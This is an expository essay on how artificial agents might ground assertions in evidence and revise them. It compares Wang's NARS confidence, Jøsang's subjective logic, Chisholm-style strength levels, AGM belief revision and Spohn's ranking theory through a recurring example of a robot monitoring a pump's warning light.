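The rules for "exactly when" and "and" base a claim about an object on the agent's earlier observations of that object. *Cognitive semantics of modal class-membership statements for artificial agents* (Żurawski, 2023) deals with claims that an object belongs to a category, which an agent may have to judge for an object it has never encountered. The agent learns the category from labelled examples and represents it by a prototype surrounded by a core, a boundary and an outer region.

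The agent needs a measure of distance to compare objects. Żurawski uses three. The simplest counts the attributes on which two objects differ, and the other two give some attributes more weight. The agent then uses a neighbourhood of the object it is describing to calculate a grounding strength for "I believe" and "it is possible". If some of the object's attributes are unknown, the agent considers the complete descriptions consistent with the known ones. Żurawski proves twelve theorems about whether the resulting sentences agree with ordinary usage, and runs simulations on data about contact lenses, tumours and the 1984 votes.

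This would let the robot say something about a newly installed pump, which the earlier rules don't allow. But its grounds would depend on how distance is measured. If the measure weights the manufacturer heavily, the robot may have hundreds of relevant cases and say "I believe this pump is failing". If the measure gives more weight to the pump's age, the robot may only be able to say "it is possible" from the same memory.

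## Does the amount of evidence matter as well as its balance?

Suppose two robots each monitor a pump with an unreliable warning light. The first robot has taken four readings, and the light matched the pump's temperature in three of them. The second has taken 400 readings, with 300 matches. The proportion is 75% for both, so a rule that uses only a proportion, like Katarzyniak's 2005 rule, treats the two robots alike. But if an engineer asks how often the light is right, the second robot can say "about three times in four", while the first has hardly any basis for saying so. One more reading will move the first robot's figure to 80% or 60%, but will move the second's by less than 0.2 percentage points.

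The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed the difference between the amount of evidence and its balance in 1921, in a chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always increases what Keynes calls the weight of the argument. Weight is the same for a claim and its negation, because anything that helps to prove one helps to disprove the other. A robot therefore can't use weight to choose between yes and no, but weight may be relevant to whether it should answer at all.

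Keynes wasn't sure that weight had much practical significance. A probability based on four readings is not a mistake just because 400 readings would give another figure, and it is not obvious when an agent should stop gathering evidence. If the robots had to make a single bet on the next check, both would bet that the light would match. But an assertion differs from a single bet because the engineer may still be relying on it next week, or may ask what supports it. The first robot is much more likely to have to take its answer back.

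### Frequency and confidence

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is meant for machines that never have enough knowledge or computing time and may always meet evidence against what they believe. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, attaches two numbers to each statement. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement, then

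frequency f = w⁺/w

confidence c = w/(w + k).

The constant k is the amount of new evidence expected in what Wang calls the "near future", and its default value is 1. Confidence is the amount of evidence the system has now divided by the total it will have once that new evidence arrives. It is 0 when there is no evidence and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, though many other formulas would do the same. Wang limits the comparison to the near future because an open system may keep receiving evidence forever, and the ratio of present evidence to all future evidence would always be 0.

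| Matching readings | Frequency | Confidence | Frequency after one more reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 or 0.80 |
| 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.748 or 0.751 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 or 1 |
| 24 of 24 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 or 1 |

The gap between the two possible frequencies in each row is 1 − c, so confidence measures how stable the frequency is. A confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the frequency has an 80% chance of being right. A single reading gives a confidence of only 0.5, but under Katarzyniak's rules one reading can be enough for "I know". Wang reserves a confidence of 1 for definitions and mathematics, so the robot cannot reach it however many readings it takes.

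Agents that record how much evidence they have can also pool it. In Wang's example, one source has observed ten crows, nine of them black, and another has observed four, three of them black. Averaging 90% and 75% gives 82.5%, but together the sources have seen 12 black crows out of 14, or about 86%. NARS can recover these totals from the frequencies and confidences. If the sources may have seen some of the same crows, adding the totals could count some crows twice, so NARS keeps only the judgement with the higher confidence.

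### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic records much the same information differently. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, builds it partly on a theory of belief functions by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, where uncertainty means a lack of evidence. As Jøsang (2016) explains in *Subjective Logic*, an opinion also includes a base rate a, the probability the agent would give the claim without any evidence about this particular case. The agent's overall probability for the claim is

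P = b + a × u.

An opinion with b = 0.4, d = 0.2, u = 0.4 and a = 0.9 therefore gives a probability of 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76.

If the agent has r observations for the claim and s against it, then

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W),

where W is normally 2. With a base rate of 0.5, four matching readings give a belief of 0.67, an uncertainty of 0.33 and a probability of 0.83. After 24 matching readings, these become 0.92, 0.08 and 0.96.

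Each such opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of an unknown proportion is. Its parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, and its mean is the probability P. With no readings and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat. Three matches in four readings give a broad hump, and 300 in 400 give a narrow spike near 0.75.

The two systems share most of their arithmetic. If W equals k, Jøsang's uncertainty is 1 minus Wang's confidence, and belief is the lower of the two frequencies in the last column of the table. Jøsang's main addition is the base rate, which helps with the lottery ticket. Someone who knows only that 999 of 1,000 tickets lost has b = 0, d = 0, u = 1 and a = 0.999. Their probability that a friend's ticket lost is 0.999, but their uncertainty is at its maximum. A rule that allows flat assertions only when uncertainty is low would forbid them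 to say "Your ticket lost", and many people think a rule should forbid this.

This works only if the designer enters the odds as a base rate. If they were entered as 999 observations for the claim and one against, uncertainty would fall to about 0.002 and the rule would permit the assertion. Subjective logic can represent the difference between odds and evidence about a particular ticket, but the designer must first decide which of the two the information is.

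### A minimum for each number

Suppose the engineer asks whether the light will match the pump's temperature at the next check. A designer could let the robot answer with an unqualified "yes" only if frequency and confidence are both at least 0.95. The robot's reason for withholding that answer then depends on which number is too low.

| Matching readings | Frequency high enough? | Confidence high enough? | Suitable answer |
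|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 | Yes | Yes | "Yes." |
| 4 of 4 | Yes | No | "It has so far, but I've only checked four times." |
| 300 of 400 | No | Yes | "Probably. It's right about three times in four." |
| 3 of 4 | No | No | "I can't tell yet." |

*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) likewise distinguishes vacuity, where evidence is missing, from dissonance, where the evidence conflicts. The engineer couldn't tell from a plain "probably" which she was dealing with, because the word would suit either.

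NARS can also combine its two numbers into an expectation,

e = (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k),

which it uses to choose between options. Four matches out of four give 0.90, and 90 out of 100 give almost the same value. That is reasonable for a single bet. But in the first case the engineer should ask for more readings, and in the second she should probably replace the light.

The same difference matters when the stakes rise. If the designer raises the minimum confidence, the robot can meet it by taking more readings. But if the light is right only three times in four, the frequency is unlikely to reach 0.95 however many readings the robot takes. So where readings are easy to take, it makes sense to be especially strict about confidence.

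Putting both kinds of uncertainty on one scale can cause errors. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives its debating agents a strength scale from 0 to 1 and interprets the values as probabilities, so a claim at 0.9 has about a 10% chance of being wrong. It labels 0 "vacuous", meaning that the claim has no credible support, but a claim with a probability of 0 is certainly false. If nobody has looked at a light, "it works" and "it doesn't work" both lack support, so both would get 0, although one of them must be true.

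### Grading reasons without counting

Some evidence is hard to count. In an example from *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023), your traffic light turns green, but you see a car on your left speeding up although its light has just turned red. You have good reason to expect the car to run the red light, but no record of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency.

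*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) grades beliefs by comparing how reasonable they are. It takes the idea from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, defined levels of justified belief to find the level that knowledge requires. An agent can believe p, believe not-p, or withhold, which means believing neither.

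| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable | Withholding is not more reasonable than believing p |
| 2. Some presumption in favour | Believing p is more reasonable than believing not-p |
| 3. Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing p is more reasonable than withholding |
| 4. Evident | Level 3, and the agent is certain of anything it would be more reasonable to believe |
| 5. Certain | Level 3, and there is nothing it would be more reasonable to believe |

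Level 3 looks like a natural minimum for a flat assertion, since it compares believing p with the option of not taking a side.

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, so a program couldn't apply these levels. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it by three tests. If both claims have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable. If a probability is missing but the agent can prove both claims, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable, where cost might mean length. Otherwise, the agent works out how much it would have to change its assumptions to prove each claim, and prefers the smaller change. (The second test is doubtful, because a long proof doesn't weaken a claim if every step is sound.)

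In their murder example, the detective knows that either Alice or Bob is the killer, that the killer owned the gun at the time, and that Alice had owned it earlier. The detective need only assume that Alice kept the gun to conclude that she did it, but has to suppose something more complicated, such as a sale, to blame Bob. So, without counting anything, the detective has some presumption that Alice is guilty, and her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt if the detective becomes certain that she kept the gun.

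*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) extends the scale to eleven values, from −5 for "certainly not" through 0 for "counterbalanced" to 5 for "certain". These values are not probabilities. Seeing something supports a belief at level 4, while being told it supports a belief only at level 1. One example is a game show where a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows has no prize, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three. A case-by-case argument for switching reaches level 4 because it relies on what the agent has perceived of the game. The popular argument that switching makes no difference reaches only level 1 because its crucial step is supported only by many people asserting it.

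The scheme is much less useful for the pump. A conclusion gets the level of its weakest premise, so a summary of 24 readings is no stronger than a summary of four. The rule also doesn't account for how small doubts add up, so a conclusion from a hundred premises at level 2 is still at level 2. By contrast, when two premises both have a frequency of 1, Wang's rule for deduction multiplies their confidences, so 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81.

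This causes a problem in the lottery example that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use to demonstrate their system. An agent knows that exactly one of a trillion tickets will win, so it is certain, at level 5, that some ticket will win. It also believes of each ticket, at level 2, that it will lose, and so concludes at level 2 that no ticket will win. The system is supposed to keep the contradiction harmless by not combining beliefs more than two levels apart. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also prove that a belief at one level is held at every lower level. The agent therefore believes at level 2 both that some ticket will win and that none will. By the definition of level 2, each belief is then more reasonable than the other, which the system's axioms rule out.

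*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) brings back counting in a version for groups of agents. A claim is more reasonable, other things being equal, if more agents believe it, and the highest of the four levels requires every agent to agree. This gives some weight to the number of supporters, but three drones that share a faulty camera would count as three.

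### Does a probability distribution already do this?

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on new evidence, can reply that a full probability distribution already contains the weight of evidence. Suppose an agent starts with a flat beta distribution for how often the light matches. After three matches in four readings, the distribution has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation (spread) of 0.18. After 300 matches in 400, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02. An agent that keeps the whole distribution can see from its spread that four readings are little evidence.

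Wang argues in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993) and *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) that one probability per belief isn't enough for an agent that has to revise its beliefs. The probability leaves out the background evidence that produced it, so the agent can't tell how much to change the probability in response to a conflicting judgement. The crow example shows that Wang is right about single probabilities.

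This reply is weaker against someone who keeps the whole beta distribution, because its parameters record the counts. Two agents can pool their evidence by adding those counts, provided that they start from the same prior and count it only once. Wang also objects that the distribution describes an unknown true proportion, and an agent that is always open to new evidence has no reason to assume that one exists. An agent that attaches probabilities to probabilities may also need a third layer to measure how good the second is, and so on. Confidence avoids this, since a confidence of c becomes 1/(2 − c) after k more units of evidence, whatever that evidence shows. But the beta distribution doesn't need a third layer either, because its parameters already determine how the next reading will change it.

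Wang acknowledges that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability yields the same intervals as NARS if the event has a constant but unknown chance and the observations are independent. NARS doesn't make these assumptions, but in practice a robot that uses past frequencies to answer a question about the next check relies on something similar. If the light's wiring has been corroding for a month, most of the 400 readings are out of date, and the engineer can't tell that from a confidence of 0.998.

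One real difference between the curve's spread and the amount of evidence is that new evidence can widen the curve. Suppose the light matches in ten readings and then fails in the eleventh. Wang's confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.92 because the robot has seen more. But the standard deviation of the beta curve also rises, from about 0.08 to 0.10, because the failure makes a wider range of frequencies plausible. Keynes warned against treating these as the same quantity, and digikar99 (2025), in the blog post *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory*, distinguishes Wang's pairs from the spread of a distribution on related grounds. A designer should use the spread to limit how far the robot's stated frequency could be off, and the count to make sure the robot has looked often enough.

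### What counts as one observation?

Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and thinks it has no best value. In a rule that sets a minimum confidence, k matters little because the designer could specify the number of readings instead. A minimum of 0.95, for example, requires 19 readings with k = 1 and 38 with k = 2. The choice of k matters more in a rule based on the expectation e. If every reading matches, an expectation of 0.95 takes nine readings with Wang's default of 1 and 18 with Jøsang's default of 2. A robot with 12 matching readings could therefore say "yes" under Wang's default but not under Jøsang's.

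It is harder to decide what counts as one reading. If the robot records the light and the temperature every second, it will have 24 matches in under half a minute and a confidence of 0.96. But if the pump was hot throughout, the robot has observed only one hot spell with the light on. It would be more sensible to count one reading each time the pump heats up or cools down, though that too is a judgement about this kind of pump. Wang treats w as the number of ideal observations that would be as strong as the actual evidence, so w doesn't have to be a literal count. The designer must still decide how many glances at the light equal one careful inspection of its wiring. Keynes thought that we can compare the weights of two bodies of evidence only in a limited range of cases, such as when one contains everything in the other and more.

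The wording of a claim also affects how much evidence counts toward it. In the original log of 24 readings, the pump was hot with the light on in 18 and cool with the light off in six. If we leave aside a further kind of evidence that Wang allows, based on shared properties, only the 18 hot readings bear on "whenever the pump is hot, the light is on", which gives a confidence of about 0.95. Only the six readings with the light off bear on "whenever the light is off, the pump is cool", which gives about 0.86. Elementary logic treats these sentences as equivalent, and Katarzyniak's 2005 ratio had a similar problem. The difference is easier to defend here, because once there are any mismatches, the share of hot readings with the light on and the share of light-off readings with a cool pump are different proportions. An engineer who finds the light off and wants to leave the pump running needs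 the second proportion, and the robot should tell her that it is based on only six readings.

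## What may an agent say after an observation contradicts what it believed?

Suppose the robot with 24 matching readings takes one more. The light is off, but the pump's temperature gauge shows that the pump is hot. The robot believed that its gauge was sound and that the light was on exactly when the pump was hot, so at least one of these beliefs must be false. Katarzyniak's 2005 rule would forbid all the robot's graded phrases about the light, even if the gauge is faulty. Belief revision instead lets the robot choose which belief to give up, and that choice determines what it may still assert.

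### Making room for new information

Most of the theory goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM represents an agent's epistemic state by a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Nobody has worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, so Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. That reading suits an agent that makes assertions, because hearers will rely on the consequences of what it tells them.

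A belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer implies p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Expansion goes badly wrong when p contradicts K, since every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic. If the robot merely added the new reading to its beliefs, it would be committed to saying that the pump is hot, that it is cool, and anything else you like. Revision avoids this by first removing the negation of p:

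K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

AGM's six basic postulates for revision are as follows, where Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X.

| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains its own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what p and its old beliefs imply |
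| Vacuity | If not-p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The agent doesn't end up contradicting itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates cover information that arrives in parts. Together they require that if q doesn't conflict with K ∗ p, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

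The robot can satisfy all of these by concluding that the gauge is faulty, that the light is, or only that at least one of them is. To choose, it needs to rank its beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed that agents should first give up their least entrenched beliefs, meaning those least useful for inquiry and deliberation. He would generally keep a law of nature and give up a single factual claim. By that standard, the robot should probably give up "this gauge is sound" before "the light tracks the heat".

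A conjunction is only as entrenched as its less entrenched part. So when the robot has to stop believing "the gauge is sound and the light tracks the heat", it gives up the less entrenched of the two beliefs and can keep the other. If they are equally entrenched, it gives up both, and the most it may say is that either the gauge or the light is at fault.

Adam Grove gave an equivalent picture using possible worlds. The worlds that fit the agent's beliefs lie at the centre, and less plausible worlds lie in larger spheres around them. When the agent learns p, it adopts the beliefs that hold in all the nearest worlds where p is true.

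### Was the belief wrong, or has the pump changed?

AGM revision is meant for learning more about a world that stays the same. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, compare it with belief update, for which Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed separate postulates. Suppose a database lists Table 7 in Office 1, and someone enters that it is in Office 2. Under revision the old entry was a mistake, whereas under update somebody has moved the table.

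The same beliefs and the same news can permit different assertions, depending on whether the news reports an existing state or a change. Suppose a robot believes that exactly one of two pumps, A and B, is running, but doesn't know which. If it looks and sees that A is running, it should revise its beliefs. Nothing conflicts with them, so it keeps "exactly one" and may say that B is off. If it instead hears that someone has just started A, it should update its beliefs by working through each possibility separately. If A was already running, B is off. If B was running, both are running now, so the robot should not say whether B is running unless it can rule out one of these possibilities.

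Friedman and Halpern think that revision needs only sentences whose truth doesn't change, even if the world does. A robot can therefore revise its beliefs while the pump is wearing out if it dates them, replacing "the light tracks the heat", which can stop being true, with "the light tracked the heat on Monday". Friedman and Halpern also show that a robot using update always attributes a surprise to a recent change, so it would conclude from the mismatched reading that something had only just failed. That is a reasonable guess about machinery, but it would make the robot overlook a fault that had been there from the start.

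Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, describe an agent that has to reconsider the past. It dips what it believes is litmus paper into a beaker, expecting the paper to turn red or blue, but the paper stays white. The natural conclusion is that it was never litmus paper. An agent that revised only its beliefs about the present might conclude that it was holding litmus paper that had stayed white, which it believes can't happen. Hunter and Delgrande therefore have the agent revise its initial beliefs to fit each observation, then work forward again through its actions.

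### Ranking possibilities by surprise

An entrenchment ordering determines how the robot revises its beliefs after one surprise, but the AGM postulates don't determine what ordering it should use for the next. Wolfgang Spohn's solution was to use numbers. *A Survey of Ranking Theory* (Spohn 2009) defines a ranking function κ that measures how firmly the agent *disbelieves* a claim. At least one possibility has rank 0, and a claim's rank is the lowest rank of any possibility in which it is true. The agent believes p when κ(not-p) is above 0, and suspends judgement when p and not-p both have rank 0.

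Ranks also have a rule for learning. The conditional rank of q given p is

κ(q | p) = κ(p and q) − κ(p).

An agent that becomes certain of p rules out every possibility in which p is false and subtracts κ(p) from the ranks of the others. The result is a new ranking, which the agent can update after the next observation.

Suppose the robot starts with the ranks in the first column below. A faulty gauge would surprise it somewhat, and a light that no longer tracked the heat would surprise it more. The table leaves out the possibility that both have failed. In the last two columns, the robot fetches more gauges, each of which also shows a hot pump while the light is off.

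| Possibility | Before | After the mismatch | Second gauge agrees | Third gauge agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sound, light tracks heat | 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Every gauge used is faulty, light tracks heat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light no longer tracks heat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the mismatch, a faulty gauge is the only possibility with rank 0, so the robot still asserts that the light tracks the heat and says that the gauge is faulty. Each further gauge that agrees with the first makes this explanation more surprising by 1, because another instrument would have to be faulty. After the second gauge, the robot can say only that either both gauges are wrong or the light is. After the third, it should tell the engineer not to trust the light. But if all three gauges share a power supply, one fault could explain all the readings, and the robot should give the second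 and third much less weight.

Ranks can also set how firmly an agent must believe something before asserting it. In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn note that we sometimes ask "Do you really believe that?", and they allow for a stricter sense of belief in which κ(not-p) must exceed some number z. Whatever z is, the resulting beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, which a threshold on probabilities doesn't guarantee. A designer could let the robot assert p flatly only when κ(not-p) is above z, and have it hedge when κ(not-p) is positive but no higher than z.

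With z = 1, the robot could say flatly before the mismatch that the light tracks the heat, because the contrary had rank 2. The contrary now has rank 1, so the robot still believes the light tracks the heat but may no longer say so flatly. It should say, "I think the light still tracks the heat and my gauge is faulty."

A value of z chosen for one machine doesn't transfer easily to another. A suitable series of contractions can reveal an agent's ranks, but only up to multiplication by a constant. Doubling all the robot's ranks wouldn't change its beliefs, but with z = 1 it could again say without qualification that the light tracks the heat. Kern-Isberner and colleagues liken this to the difficulty of comparing how much two people want something.

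### Saying what someone ought to do

Judea Pearl built an explicit condition for assertion on such a ranking. It covers advice of the form "you ought to do A if C", not plain factual claims. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993), the epistemic state has three parts: a belief ranking κ, a causal network Γ showing what directly influences what, and a utility ranking μ that grades possibilities from very bad to very good. The agent may assert the advice exactly when

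μ(A; κ_A(ω | C)) > μ(true; κ(ω | C)).

ω stands for a possible world. The left side is the utility rank the agent expects if it observes C and then does A, and the right side is the rank it expects if it observes C and takes no action. Pearl treats each step in the utility and surprise rankings as an order of magnitude. A harm of level 2 that would be surprising to degree 1 therefore counts as a harm of level 1, and any harm whose degree of surprise equals or exceeds its level is ignored.

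Pearl's example is "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella." Getting wet has utility −1, and rain from a clear sky has a surprise rank of 1. When it is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility (rank 0), so going without an umbrella has utility −1, taking one has utility 0, and the agent may give the advice. When the sky is clear, the rank of 1 offsets the utility of −1, so both options have utility 0 and the agent may not say "you ought to take an umbrella".

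The causal network distinguishes making something happen from observing that it happened. If you find the ground wet during a drought, you may suspect rain, but not if you have just watered it. Similarly, the robot can't heat the pump by switching on the warning light.

Just after the mismatch, the robot believes that the gauge is faulty and the pump is cool. A hot pump has rank 1. If leaving a hot pump running has utility −2 and switching it off does almost no harm, leaving the pump alone has a utility rank of −1. The condition then allows the robot to say "you ought to switch the pump off", although it doesn't believe that the pump is hot. If leaving a hot pump running had utility −1 instead, the robot could not say this. The stakes affect the advice through μ but don't change the robot's beliefs.

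Pearl doesn't apply this to factual claims, but a designer could treat asserting p as an action. Suppose the robot believes p, a true assertion does good of level j (at least 1), a false one does harm of level i, and silence scores 0. Asserting p then comes out ahead when

j > i − κ(not-p), or κ(not-p) > i − j.

The required firmness z is therefore i − j, the number of orders of magnitude by which the possible harm exceeds the benefit. It serves the same purpose for ranks as the assertion threshold does for credences, but it is much coarser.

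### Remembering every reading

In Friedman and Halpern's systems, the agent's state is the sequence of observations it has made so far, ⟨o₁, …, oₘ⟩, and it never forgets any of them. It *knows* whatever holds in every situation compatible with that sequence, and *believes* whatever holds in the most plausible of those situations.

They illustrate this with an agent that tests a circuit by setting its inputs and reading its outputs. Even if every test comes out right, the agent doesn't know that the circuit is sound, because a fault might show up only in a test it hasn't run. It may still believe that the circuit is sound if it ranks possibilities with fewer faulty components as more plausible. If the results fit a failure of component 1, of component 3, or of components 2 and 7 together, it believes that either 1 or 3 has failed, but not both. The robot's ranks would likewise suit a gauge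 with one part that can fail and a light with two bulbs. The conditions for saying "I know" are much stricter here than under Katarzyniak's rules.

Friedman and Halpern prove that their systems can reproduce any AGM revision of an initial belief set, but only under strong assumptions. One is that the agent learns nothing from an observation beyond the fact observed. This fails for someone trekking in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston, because they also learn something about television in Nepal. Another assumption is that observations are always true. Friedman and Halpern had argued in *Belief revision: A critique* (1996) that anyone proposing a rule for changing beliefs should spell out the scenario it is for. A rule that assumes true observations, for example, does not suit an agent whose gauges may be faulty.

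If the robot's observation is "the gauge shows hot", it can safely accept it, as Success requires. If the observation is "the pump is hot", Success would commit the robot to whatever a broken gauge shows. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, therefore separate observing p from p's being true. Each possibility w has a rank, and each observation o has a rank of its own in w, which measures how surprising o would be if w were the case. The new rank of w is

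κ(o | w) + κ(w) − the lowest such total for any possibility.

This lets the robot treat the mismatch as a temporary glitch. Suppose a mismatched reading would have rank 3 if everything worked and rank 0 if either part had failed. Adding these to the earlier ranks gives 3 for "everything works", 1 for a faulty gauge and 2 for a failed light, and subtracting 1 from each leaves 2, 0 and 1. The robot blames the gauge, as before, but it hasn't ruled out that everything works. If a matching reading would have rank 1 with either part broken, three of them in a row bring the ranks back to 0, 1 and 2. The robot may then say again that its gauge is sound.

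In this version, the agent's beliefs depend on how often it has made each observation, not on the order of the observations. Under Success, by contrast, an agent that had observed p twice as often as not-p would still have to believe not-p if it had observed not-p last.

Repeating an observation doesn't always persuade the agent that it is true, nor should it. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, people who earn over $100,000 mostly ignore a salary survey, while people who earn $90,000 are more likely to answer "$100,000" than those who really earn it. Each further answer of "$100,000" therefore makes a salary of $90,000 more plausible. Repeated observations of p are certain to convince the agent if p is possible and observing p is less surprising in every situation where p is true than in any where it is false.

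Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, show what happens to an agent that discards whatever its sensors contradict. The agent is in Room 1 and the lights in both rooms are off. It considers two situations:

- it is in Room 2 with both lights on (rank 0)
- it is in Room 1 with both lights off (rank 1).

A faulty light sensor reports "on", so the agent discards the second situation, which is the true one. An accurate sensor then reports that the agent is in Room 1, which rules out the only situation left. In Ma and colleagues' system, the agent instead raises the rank of any situation that a reading contradicts, here by 2, and lowers the others until the most plausible of them has rank 0. The true situation rises to 3 after the faulty reading and falls to 0 after the accurate one, while the false situation ends at 2.

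If bad readings are rare enough, the agent will provably be right almost all the time in the long run. But every situation that contradicts the latest reading is ranked above 0, so the agent always believes its latest reading. After a single mismatch, a robot that took "the pump is hot" as its reading would tell the engineer that the light had failed, and might retract that claim a minute later.

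### Does the agent have to keep its reasons?

If the 24 earlier temperatures came from the gauge, a robot that blames the gauge also casts doubt on its grounds for trusting the light. In this log the doubt is probably small, because a gauge that had been broken all along would be unlikely to have agreed with the light 24 times, across both hot and cool readings. But if every reading had been hot with the light on, a gauge stuck on "hot" and a light stuck on would explain them all. A ranking reflects this dependence only if the designer built it in. A robot that had recorded that it trusts the light because of these gauge readings could find the problem itself.

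Researchers have long disagreed over whether an agent needs to store such reasons. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes the foundations approach, on which an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. Doyle's truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s worked this way, recording the reasons for each belief and dropping the belief when its reasons failed. On the coherence approach, usually associated with AGM, the agent keeps as many of its beliefs as it consistently can, regardless of where they came from.

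Suppose the robot concluded last week that a bearing was worn, only because the gauge showed high temperatures. It now believes the gauge was faulty then too. The bearing could still be worn, so on the coherence approach the robot may keep that belief. But if it says "the bearing is worn" and the engineer asks how it knows, it can't give her a reason. On the foundations approach, the robot gives up the belief and says it no longer has any reason to think the bearing is worn.

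A belief base stores less than a full set of reasons but more than a belief set. It contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently, and the agent derives the rest when it needs them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

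If you had asked Bob beforehand how he knew about Smith's vote, he could have mentioned the party. Abe could only have repeated himself, unless he also remembered where he got the belief. So a belief base doesn't always contain an answer to "How do you know?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against equating bases with the foundations approach.

An AGM theorist can reproduce the difference between Abe and Bob by giving them the same belief set but different rules for choosing what to give up. Del Val proved more generally, in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994), that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent. But two robots that go through exactly the same changes of belief may still differ in what they can tell an engineer. A robot that consults stored reasons can say "the gauge read 90 degrees on Tuesday", which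 the engineer can check. A robot that consults an ordering of its beliefs can say "I would give up other beliefs first", which the engineer can do very little with.

Pollock and Gillies go further in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, arguing that no account of belief revision can work if it considers only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. It must also consider the arguments that support those beliefs, because new information can defeat an argument without contradicting its conclusion. For example, the discovery that the gauge was faulty defeats the argument for the claim about the bearing without showing that the claim is false.

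Ranking theory offers a compromise. In Kern-Isberner and colleagues' definition, p is a reason for q if the agent would believe q more firmly, or disbelieve it less firmly, given p than given not-p. A robot with only a ranking could therefore search its beliefs for something that supports its claim. But what supports the claim now may not be what led the robot to make it, and an engineer tracing an error needs that history.

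Keeping a history of observations takes storage. In Boutilier and colleagues' simpler systems, the agent can form new beliefs without its old observations because its current ranks summarize them. Revision therefore takes fewer resources, but a robot that deletes its log to save space can no longer say which readings its ranks came from.

### Taking back what it said

Contraction changes the robot's beliefs, but the engineer may still be relying on what it told her. A belief set contains no record of past assertions or of who heard them, so the designer has to add one. The robot can then search this record for claims it no longer believes or no longer has grounds for.

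What the robot should say about its earlier claims depends on what went wrong. If the light never tracked the heat, its earlier "yes" was false and it should say so. If the light failed this morning, yesterday's "yes" may have been true, and the robot should report a change rather than a mistake. It should withdraw its claim about the bearing without denying it, because a faulty gauge is not evidence that the bearing is sound. The robot would have trouble telling these cases apart if it stored only its current beliefs. Keeping its dated observations would also let it work out what it had believed when it spoke and explain that its answer was reasonable at the time.

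An agent may have to withdraw an entire diagnosis after one observation. In Friedman and Halpern's circuit example, when a test result fits none of the agent's current explanations, the agent discards them all and adopts explanations with more faults. If it had told an engineer that the only faulty part was component 1 or component 3, it should now withdraw the whole claim, even if a new explanation includes component 1 as one of two faulty parts.

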